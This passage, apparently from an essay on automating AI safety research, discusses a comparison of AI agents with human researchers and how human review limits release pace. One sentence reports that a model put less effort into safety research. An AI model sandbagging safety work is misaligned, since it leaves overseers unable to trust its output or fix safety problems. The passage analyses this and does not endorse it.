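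The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved every benchmark without making the model less capable, so the standard to beat was low. Even so, the agents made progress on real safety problems without human taste.

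Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests, so people had to judge which set of benchmarks captured different forms of the same problem. They accept Bowkis and colleagues' concern about tasks that are hard to supervise, and they limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure. With automation, a lab could therefore make rapid progress on known problems but much slower progress on deciding whether those are the right ones to work on.

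Separately, models may put less effort into safety research, as OpenAI reported of one of its models in November 2026.

Scarce research judgement slows safety work only if labs wait for it. If a company won't release a model until its best researchers have assessed the safety evidence, it can release models only as often as those researchers have time to assess them. If it lets models make the assessment instead, safety research could move as fast as the rest of its work, but the company might not discover a mistake until after the release.
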